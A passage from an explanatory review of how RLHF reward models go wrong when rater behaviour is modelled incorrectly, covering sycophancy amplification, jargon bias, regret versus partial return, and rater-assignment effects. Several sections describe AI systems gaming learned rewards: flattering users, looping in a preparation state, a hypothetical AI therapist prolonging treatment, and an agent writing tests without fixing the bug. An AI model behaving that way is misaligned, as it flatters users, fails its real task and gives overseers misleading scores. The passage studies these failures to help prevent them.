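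No one appears to have run this experiment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues included chance events, but they collected only pairwise comparisons, and only ten people answered the plain question of which path they preferred. Wang and Pananjady varied the batch, but their raters judged the size of circles, which doesn't require evaluating a decision or ignoring luck.

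## What happens when the wrong model is assumed

No rater follows a preference model exactly, so assuming one introduces some error into every reward model. Some of these errors only make the differences between answers less clear. Others give extra reward for something the raters never meant to favor, and training then pushes the AI system toward it.

### Random slips and consistent leanings

A simulation by Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, shows the difference. They used questions designed to trigger well-known errors of judgment, such as anchoring. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one, and the researchers set how often simulated raters preferred the biased one. They then trained a reward model on those preferences and used it to train a language model with reinforcement learning.

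Before this training, the language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Afterwards, it did so 47.9% of the time when the raters had favoured the two answers equally often, and 1.8% of the time when they had favoured the biased answer three times in four. An even split contains no information about which answer is better, so the model changed little. A three-to-one split favours the wrong answer, and training pushed the model's preference for it to an extreme that no rater had expressed.

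Collecting more judgments can compensate for raters' random errors, but not for a consistent bias. Reversing 30% of labels at random reduces an 80% majority to 62%, as described earlier, so a developer needs at least six times as many judgments to be equally sure which answer most raters prefer. If raters give an extra point to any answer that agrees with the user, the fitted reward function will include that point, and with more judgments the developer will only estimate it more precisely.

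### How training magnifies a leaning

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens next for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. With the usual penalty on drift from the original model, ideal training multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here $r$ is the answer's learned reward, and $\eta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. If $g$ is 1 for answers that agree with the false belief and 0 for the rest, the share of agreeing answers changes by

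$$\frac{\text{Cov}(g, e^{\eta r})}{\text{average of } e^{\eta r}}$$

with both quantities calculated over the original model's answers. Agreement therefore increases exactly when agreeing answers are overrepresented among those with high rewards.

Suppose the original model agrees half the time, and agreeing answers earn 0.5 more than corrections. Training with $\eta = 1$ raises the share of agreeing answers to 62%, and $\eta = 4$ raises it to 88%. If the original model agrees only 1% of the time, the same training raises the share to 1.6% and 7%. A model that already answers accurately is partly protected, because it produces few agreeing answers for training to reinforce.

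Training can make agreeing answers more common even when their average reward is lower than that of corrections. Suppose corrections are worth 0, half the agreeing answers are tactful and worth 1, and the other half are blatant and worth −2. Agreeing answers are then worth −0.5 on average. Starting from an even split between corrections and agreeing answers, weak training with $\eta = 0.2$ reduces agreement to 49%. But $\eta = 1$ increases it to 59% and $\eta = 4$ to 96%, because tactful answers become most of the output. A developer who tested only a lightly trained version would think the reward model discouraged sycophancy.

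To see how common such leanings are, Shapira and colleagues took questions where the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then used a reward model to pick the best of several replies. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on questions where the reward model favoured it, and less common on the rest. This confirms that a leaning in the reward model affects behaviour, but the researchers didn't measure raters, so we can't tell how much of the leaning came from them.

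A reward model can also favor a feature more strongly than its raters did. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon or vagueness, while preserving the rest. Across five features, the preference models they tested disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, reward models did so more than half the time.

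This may start in the training data, where raters had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it. They may have liked something that tends to accompany jargon, such as expertise, but a reward model can fit their choices by rewarding the jargon itself. We can't tell from the size of such an imbalance whether it is an error. Raters had chosen structured answers, such as lists, over unstructured ones 65.5% of the time, yet structure was the feature on which reward models and people agreed most.

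### Adjusting the noise level

A developer who distrusts the raters could keep the Boltzmann model and lower $\beta$, which makes mistakes more probable under the model. When the learned rewards can take any size, this only changes their scale. Lowering $\beta$ matters when the developer has fixed the range of possible rewards in advance or wants to combine several kinds of feedback.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek et al., 2022) found that overestimating $\beta$ does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a rater slips and picks the worse of two answers, whose reward is lower by 2. The true reward function gives that choice a probability of about 12% if $\beta = 1$ but only about 0.005% if $\beta = 5$, so with the higher value a single slip nearly rules out the true reward function. Underestimating $\beta$ is safer because, if a person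 never slips, the true reward function remains among the best explanations at any $\beta$.

Researchers estimated $\beta$ by giving people a known reward function and observing how well they pursued it. In simulations, this improved inferences about simulated people who neglected distant rewards, but not about optimists, who overestimated their chances of good outcomes. Even where it helped, an algorithm that knew the actual bias often did much better. In a test with seven people, estimating $\beta$ helped when they demonstrated a task with deliberately slippery controls, but made little difference when they compared two routes, which they found easy.

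A single noise level can represent how reliable raters are, but not the direction of their bias. When Horter and colleagues trained a language model on the three-to-one data with fixed values of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1, it answered correctly only about 2% of the time at every value. They then had another language model estimate how likely the chosen answer in each judgment was to reflect a bias, and lowered $\beta$ for the suspicious judgments. For example, one sound vote with a $\beta$ of 0.9 outweighs three biased votes with a $\beta$ of 0.1 each. This method raised the share of correct answers to 67.6%.

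The improvement depended on detecting the bias. The share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judging model identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four on which it was close to guessing. Deciding what counts as a bias is also much easier when the researchers have written a correct answer to every question. With ordinary requests, the judging model might mistake an unusual value for a bias and suppress it.

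### Biases that help when the algorithm knows about them

A known bias can make a person's rewards easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and tested how well an algorithm could infer their rewards from their behaviour. In one environment, a person walks across ice toward one of two rewards. The distant one is worth 4, and the nearby one is worth either 1 or nothing.

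Someone who plans well goes for the reward of 4 whether the nearby reward is worth 1 or 0, so their route doesn't show which it is. A myopic person, who looks only a few steps ahead, goes for the nearby reward if it is worth anything. An algorithm that knows the person is myopic can therefore infer the nearby reward's value from their route.

Given the same route, an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann choice greatly overestimates the nearby reward, because under that model a person is likely to choose it only if it is worth nearly as much as the distant one. The myopic person's behaviour is more informative than the good planner's only if the algorithm assumes the right model.

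Chan and colleagues found the same advantage in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, where guessing gives the true one a probability of 25%. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they wanted, so watching them barely improved on guessing. Among drivers who planned three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed tried to overtake by going off the road. Watching the three-step drivers raised the typical probability of the true reward function to 50%.

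In randomly generated environments, every bias tested except one based on prospect theory was, at some strength, more informative than perfect planning. But wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice did far more damage than the biases themselves did when the algorithm modelled them correctly. It could even be worse than ignoring the behaviour. In many cases, having the right type of bias in the model, without its exact strength, was enough to do better than assuming Boltzmann choice.

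These simulated people demonstrated behaviour instead of rating it, and each had one bias that the researchers had written as a formula. Real raters probably have several biases, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that nobody can identify them from choices alone.

### How much damage a small error can do

No model of a rater will ever be exact, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it doesn't always. Suppose the data include a driver's turn of exactly 12.3 degrees. The driver's values may have made that exact angle unusually likely. This spike in probability can be so narrow that it hardly affects the driver's overall behaviour, yet leaving it out of the model can lead to a completely different inferred reward function.

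They consider such cases contrived, and they also proved a more hopeful result. If $\theta$ is the set of numbers that defines the reward function, then under certain conditions

$$\text{average of } \|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D_{KL}$$

The left side is the squared error in the learned reward function. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's true choice probabilities and the assumed ones. The constant $c$ is larger when the probability of the choices falls faster as $\theta$ moves away from its best value. Because the bound applies to the squared error, reducing the divergence to a quarter of its value halves the largest typical error in $\theta$ that the bound allows.

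To test this with human data, Hong and colleagues had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. An algorithm that assumed near-perfect play inferred the wrong location for the pad. The error shrank as the researchers made the assumed model more like the players.

Other theorists are less optimistic. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines the exact conditions under which a wrong model of behaviour does no harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, extended this to errors of a given size and concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. The more hopeful result from Hong and colleagues assumes that the data single out one reward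 function and that choice probabilities respond smoothly to changes in it. They give a simple navigation problem where the smoothness condition fails.

The size of the error in the reward function also doesn't determine how badly an agent will behave, because a small error can reverse the best policy and a large one can leave it unchanged.

### Regret read as reward

Suppose raters judge clips by regret, but the developer assumes they add up the rewards inside each clip. The algorithm fits a score to every move, and the developer uses that score as the move's reward. Knox and colleagues showed that the score approximates the move's negative regret. In the van task, a correct move should score 0 and a wrong move −2.

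These numbers are far from the true rewards, yet they lead to the same driving. Whatever the discount factor, the best possible total from any cell is 0, and a van can achieve it only by never making a wrong move. The scores can also speed up training. With the true rewards, the van has to learn that a move costing $1 brings it closer to $50, whereas a regret score shows immediately whether the move was right. In simulations, a standard trial-and-error algorithm learned faster from the fitted scores than from the true rewards.

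The danger is again a constant shift in the scores, which comparing equal-length clips can't reveal. If every score is 1.5 too high, driving one cell back and one cell forward earns −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, so the van scores highest by repeating this and never arriving. If the scores are too low, an agent may end a task it should continue.

Knox and colleagues compared this use of the scores with choosing the highest-scoring action in each state, a method that isn't affected by adding a constant to every score. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which method would do better from whether the most rewarding round trip had a positive or negative total. Adding clips that continue after the end of the task brought the scores closer to the right level but didn't fully correct them.

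Standard fine-tuning of chatbots follows from either preference model, because under both, the answer with the highest score also has the highest $Q^*$. Under partial return, the score is the reward, which equals $Q^*$ when $\gamma = 0$. Under regret, the score is $Q^* - V^*$, and $V^*$ is the same for every answer to a given request.

The choice of model would matter if a developer added up the scores over a whole conversation. If the scores measure regret and are slightly too high, the chatbot could get a higher total by keeping the conversation going.

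### Means read as ends

If raters score by regret, even the best move scores no more than zero. They may instead favour a step because of the situation it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that treating such judgments as rewards can be disastrous. For example, if someone chooses vegetables over ice cream for their health, an assistant that infers they love vegetables has mistaken a means for an end.

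Their example has three states, which we can call waiting, preparation and goal. Waiting earns 0, preparation earns −1, and reaching the goal earns a large reward, say 100. An agent that tries to leave the waiting state has a small chance of succeeding at each step, say 1%. From preparation it can stay or move on to the goal, and after the goal it returns to waiting. On average, an agent that always tries to move on spends 100 steps waiting, one preparing and one at the goal, so it earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step.

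Now suppose raters compare single steps from the same state by bootstrapped return, which includes the value of the state each step leads to. Being in preparation is worth about 97 more than waiting, because it saves an average of 100 steps at 0.97 each. If the developer assumes partial return, the algorithm records that value as a reward for preparation itself. The last column shows what happens if the learned reward is 95% true reward and only 5% value:

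| | True reward | Value read as reward | 5% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Average per step if the agent always moves on | 0.97 | 1.92 | 1.02 |
| Average per step if it stays in preparation | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |

With either learned reward, the agent does best by staying in preparation forever, which is the worst possible behaviour under the true reward. In this example, a mixture containing just over 2% value is enough to cause this behaviour. Regret would have avoided the problem, because each extra step in preparation would score −1.97 and moving on would score 0.

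Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment vulnerable. The agent can't visit the truly rewarding state often, and it can easily remain in a state that is useful only as preparation. They cite an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

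They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment may begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, and therapists judging transcripts would rightly approve. If the learned reward is for that exercise, the AI could get more reward by repeating it than by curing the patient, because a cured patient stops coming. A developer would probably notice and fix this failure, but the AI might then get stuck on another intermediate step.

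### What good results can hide

RLHF's success is good evidence that fitted rewards usually put single answers in a sensible order. Contractors usually preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, and a reward model with seriously wrong values everywhere could hardly have achieved that. But this doesn't show that raters judge by partial return, since the same training works if they judge by regret. Knox and colleagues explicitly warn against treating the partial return model's results as a reason to trust it.

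Some errors go unnoticed because the evaluation contains the same errors. If raters add a point for flattery, a chatbot that learns to flatter will beat an otherwise identical one in 73% of comparisons, and the developer will record an improvement. Tests of the reward model can miss errors too. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature lost, which reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, stayed about the same, so a developer relying on it would have had little reason to prefer the corrected version.

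A reward model that is accurate on the data developers collected can also fail once it is used to train a system. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which RLHF lowers the true rate of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive beforehand. Suppose answers that cite references are usually more accurate, so a reward model learns to favour references. A chatbot trained on that reward may add references to all its answers, including the wrong ones, so that references no longer indicate accuracy.

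Other errors appear only over many steps, when an AI can repeat a useful intermediate step instead of finishing the task. For example, if raters approve each time an AI agent repairing a program writes a test, and the developer adds up those approvals, the agent may keep writing tests and never fix the bug. Its scores would be excellent, so the developer would have to check whether the program works to discover the problem.

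## Asking people differently

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran five experiments with the delivery van game, one of which moved on to a spaceship game, to try to make raters' judgments fit a chosen preference model more closely. Participants always learned how everything in the game raised or lowered the score before they judged any clips.

The researchers measured conformity, or how often people chose the clip that the target model scores higher. They also checked whether the answers led to better learned rewards. To do this, they divided the answers into training sets of various sizes, fitted the target model to each, and counted how often the resulting policy drove almost perfectly. They compared these counts by eye, without a statistical test.

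| Method | People per condition | Target model | Conformity, control group | Conformity with the method | Better learned rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39, control 42 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| | 43, control 42 | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | No, worse |
| | 10 | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
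| | 10 | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Yes |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| | 9 | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Yes |
| Rewording, with chance events | 10 | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Yes |
| | 10 | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Only with more data |

### Showing, training and rewording

In the first experiment, everyone answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" One group saw each clip's partial return, another saw its regret, labeled "opportunity cost", and the control group saw neither. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but many evidently did.

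The size of the effect is uncertain because the groups judged different mixes of pairs. One van finished early, by reaching the destination or hitting a sheep, in 46% of the partial return group's pairs, 41% of the regret group's and 21% of the control group's. Such pairs are probably easier, and the researchers had excluded anyone who ever preferred hitting a sheep. The method is only a proof of concept, since a developer who could calculate partial return or regret would already know the reward function.

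The second experiment avoided the first problem by giving all groups the same 500 pairs. Two groups each learned to calculate one quantity and practised with feedback. One then judged clips by "score so far" (partial return), and the other by "biggest possible final score" (which gives the same ranking as regret when clips share a starting point). Both groups' answers matched the quantity they had been taught better than the control group's did, but the answers based on partial return produced worse rewards.

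The reason is that comparing the partial returns of equally long clips can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward. Only 72 of the 500 pairs included a clip that ended early. When the researchers added 50 artificial judgments of clips that reached the destination early, the partial return model learned better rewards from every group's answers. So raters can follow a model faithfully and still provide poor data if the pairs they see aren't enough to identify the reward function under that model.

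Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also had to replace 9 of 19 people in both the control and partial return groups for inattention or poor understanding of the game, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group. Regret training may have taught people the game in addition to the rule. The researchers reply that a group that merely understood the game better should have fitted both models best, and no group did.

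In the third experiment, people had the same training with the van, then learned the spaceship game's rewards and judged clips from it. Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue was the reason. On a scale from 1 for "very easy" to 7 for "very difficult", the regret group rated staying focused at 2.4 and the partial return group at 1.2. Both scores are low, though, and regret training may have had little room to improve people's answers, because the control group already agreed with regret 72.9% of the time. The regret group's answers still produced better rewards than the control group's, but with ten people per group, that could be chance.

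Rewording the question is the easiest method. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" The question became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. Only the partial return wording had a statistically significant effect on conformity. Even that result is fragile, because the test treats the answers as independent although each person gave about 50. If two of the nine people had matched the model 47 percentage points more often than the rest, they alone would account for the whole gain.

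In the version with tunnels, neither new question made answers match its intended target significantly better. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to favour the change in expected return, but it significantly shifted answers toward regret instead. Asking about decision-making, if anything, made people follow regret less. Baron and Hershey's subjects also took lucky results into account when asked explicitly about the quality of the thinking, so changing the wording may not be enough to make people ignore luck.

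### Steering or listening

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that these methods change only how people express their preferences, in reply to the objection that the methods influence people's preferences instead of measuring them. A shopper, for example, can say that one jacket is cheaper and the other is nicer without any change of taste.

This reply is convincing in the van task. The researchers asked the trained groups how often they agreed that their rule picked the better path, with 7 meaning "always". The regret group averaged 6.3 and the partial return group 4.2. The second group evidently answered by a rule it only partly agreed with. This is harmless if the algorithm treats the answers as reports of the score so far, but calling them the raters' preferences would be misleading.

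None of the experiments tests the reply when raters must supply their own values, because even the spaceship players learned their rewards from the researchers. It may not hold there. *Annotation Sensitivity* cites survey research showing that wording affects answers about opinions more than answers about facts, and the van's costs are facts. If people construct preferences while answering, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, they may have no finished reward function for the question to leave unchanged. Training could also change values directly, because someone who corrects raters' practice judgments of kindness may teach them an idea of kindness along with the rule.

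A developer could test the reply without knowing the raters' values. Two randomly chosen groups would judge the same conversations, one by their immediate outcomes and the other by the quality of the chatbot's decisions. The developer would then fit each group's answers using the model that matches its question. If the question affects only how raters express their values, both fits should recover roughly the same values. If a reassuring phrase is instead worth as much as a correct fact in the first fit but a fifth as much in the second, either the question changed what people valued or at least one of the models is wrong.

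### Changes to the rating form

Other measures don't depend on a particular preference model. The most direct evidence is for breaking long answers into parts. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and Weinkauf, 2025) introduced a screen that does this and tested it with 160 people. The screen raised the accuracy of their judgments by 5% on average and helped most when they were unsure, but it added 18 seconds per judgment, or five hours per thousand judgments. Most studies of rating forms measure only whether raters agree, which is weaker evidence because raters can agree on a mistake.

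A similar idea is to ask about each quality separately. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) has raters score helpfulness from 0 to 3 while ignoring safety, with a written description for each score. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged separately how similar two answers were in form and in meaning. This showed that the use of lists, for example, mattered mainly for form, which a single similarity score would have hidden. But people may still not judge each quality separately, since most of Prolific's participants seem to have answered every question from one general impression.

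The case for worked examples of each score is weaker. They can bring raters' scores closer together, but the chatbot experiment with standard replies couldn't show that this made the scores more accurate. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) found that in 14 language benchmarks, workers who wrote test items copied patterns from the examples in their instructions. Raters don't write the answers they score, but there is a similar risk that they learn to look for whatever the examples of a top score have in common.

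Repeating some items adds little work and shows how far a rater's answers can be trusted. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare answers to their own past ChatGPT requests, and ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". That gap could be chance with so few repeats, but because of it the researchers used only the strong preferences for their reward model. This left 291 of 821 judgments and discarded the close calls, where a developer may most need guidance.

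*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) instead repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios and gives more weight to participants who answer them consistently. This can give more weight to people who aren't considering the scenarios, because someone who always clicks the first option is also consistent.

Raters also need a way to decline to choose. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 judgments were "about the same". *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues, from theory and simulation, that forcing a choice in such cases makes the reward model misjudge how strong preferences are. "Can't tell" is different from a tie, so developers should record it separately. In the van training experiment, the control group chose "can't tell" for 27 of the 500 pairs, the regret group for 9 and the partial return group for 3. All three groups saw the same clips, so apparently much of the control group's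 uncertainty was about how to judge the clips.

Putting items in random order takes almost no effort. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that people chose the second of two answers almost exactly half the time, while all three AI judges tested chose it more often than the first, one of them in more than 60% of pairs. For human raters, random order may therefore be more useful as protection against changing standards than against a preference for one position. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), one annotator called 5.6% of recent items "annoying" in a first batch and 10% in a second on another day. Because the items came in random order, the change affected every group of items alike, and comparisons between groups remained fairly safe.

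Shuffling can also remove context that raters need. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) found that raters agreed more about the emotion in spoken remarks when they heard the remarks in random order. But the surrounding conversation can change what a remark means, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the ratings were better.

### Tired or distressed raters

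A rater's judgment may also change with their condition. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under sustained strain may come to favour answers that validate feelings immediately and postpone practical advice. The paper proposes a way to audit for such changes, but it reports no evidence that the problem exists in any model's training data.

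Suppose a fifth of all judgments come from raters in this state, and it raises their chance of choosing the validating answer from 50% to 65%. The overall share rises to 53%, and the Boltzmann model gives validating answers an extra 0.12. Hiring more raters under the same conditions may do little to help measure that shift. If raters work in groups of 200 and answers within a group correlate at 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

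The hypothesis predicts that raters prefer validation more as they see more disturbing material, and that models trained on their judgments show this preference mainly in conversations about distress. The proposed audit compares models' answers to 200 prompts, a quarter of them neutral. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that answers alone can't identify the cause, because a company might have made its chatbot warm on purpose. They also note that public evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little about people who rank chatbot answers. Companies with records of who judged what and when could test the idea much more directly, for example by showing raters the same pairs early and late in a shift.

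### Who judges what

Honest, careful ratings can still produce a slanted model, depending on which rater gets which item. Suppose Alice tends to find health answers unsafe and Bob tends to find political answers unsafe. If Alice judges a political answer and Bob a health answer, both answers will probably pass, but if they swap, both will probably fail.

Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, simulated an organizer who exploits such differences. They used existing data in which 48 people had rated the hazards in short videos, and assumed that each person could rate only 18 of 288 training videos. The organizer knew everyone's ratings of other videos and chose which three people would rate each training video. Models trained on the selected ratings then scored new videos. The organizer could raise the scores by 3.6 points out of 100 or lower them by 3.5, compared with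 assignments that ignored past ratings. The share of videos flagged as highly hazardous rose by 12 percentage points or fell by 9.

Results for chatbot safety varied more. Steering upward raised the share of answers flagged as unsafe by 63 percentage points in one split of the data and by 5 in another. In a larger design, the effect was not clearly different from zero. The organizer also needs detailed records of each person's past ratings. When there were only 16 past video ratings per person, steering with a person's own history worked no better, within the margin of error, than steering with other people's.

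The most effective remedy was setting half the assignments in advance, using a public rule that ignores past judgments. In the main video test, this cut the gap between the upward and downward models from 7.0 points to 2.8 without changing the number of ratings. Requiring each person to judge a fixed number of items from each content group helped with the videos but did not clearly help with the chatbot answers.

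Randomly assigning every item would prevent the organizer from steering the dataset, but a developer may have good reasons to send medical answers to pharmacists. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that audits record the assignment rule and what the organizer knew. Checking how many people took part and how much each contributed would not have revealed a problem in any of the steered datasets.
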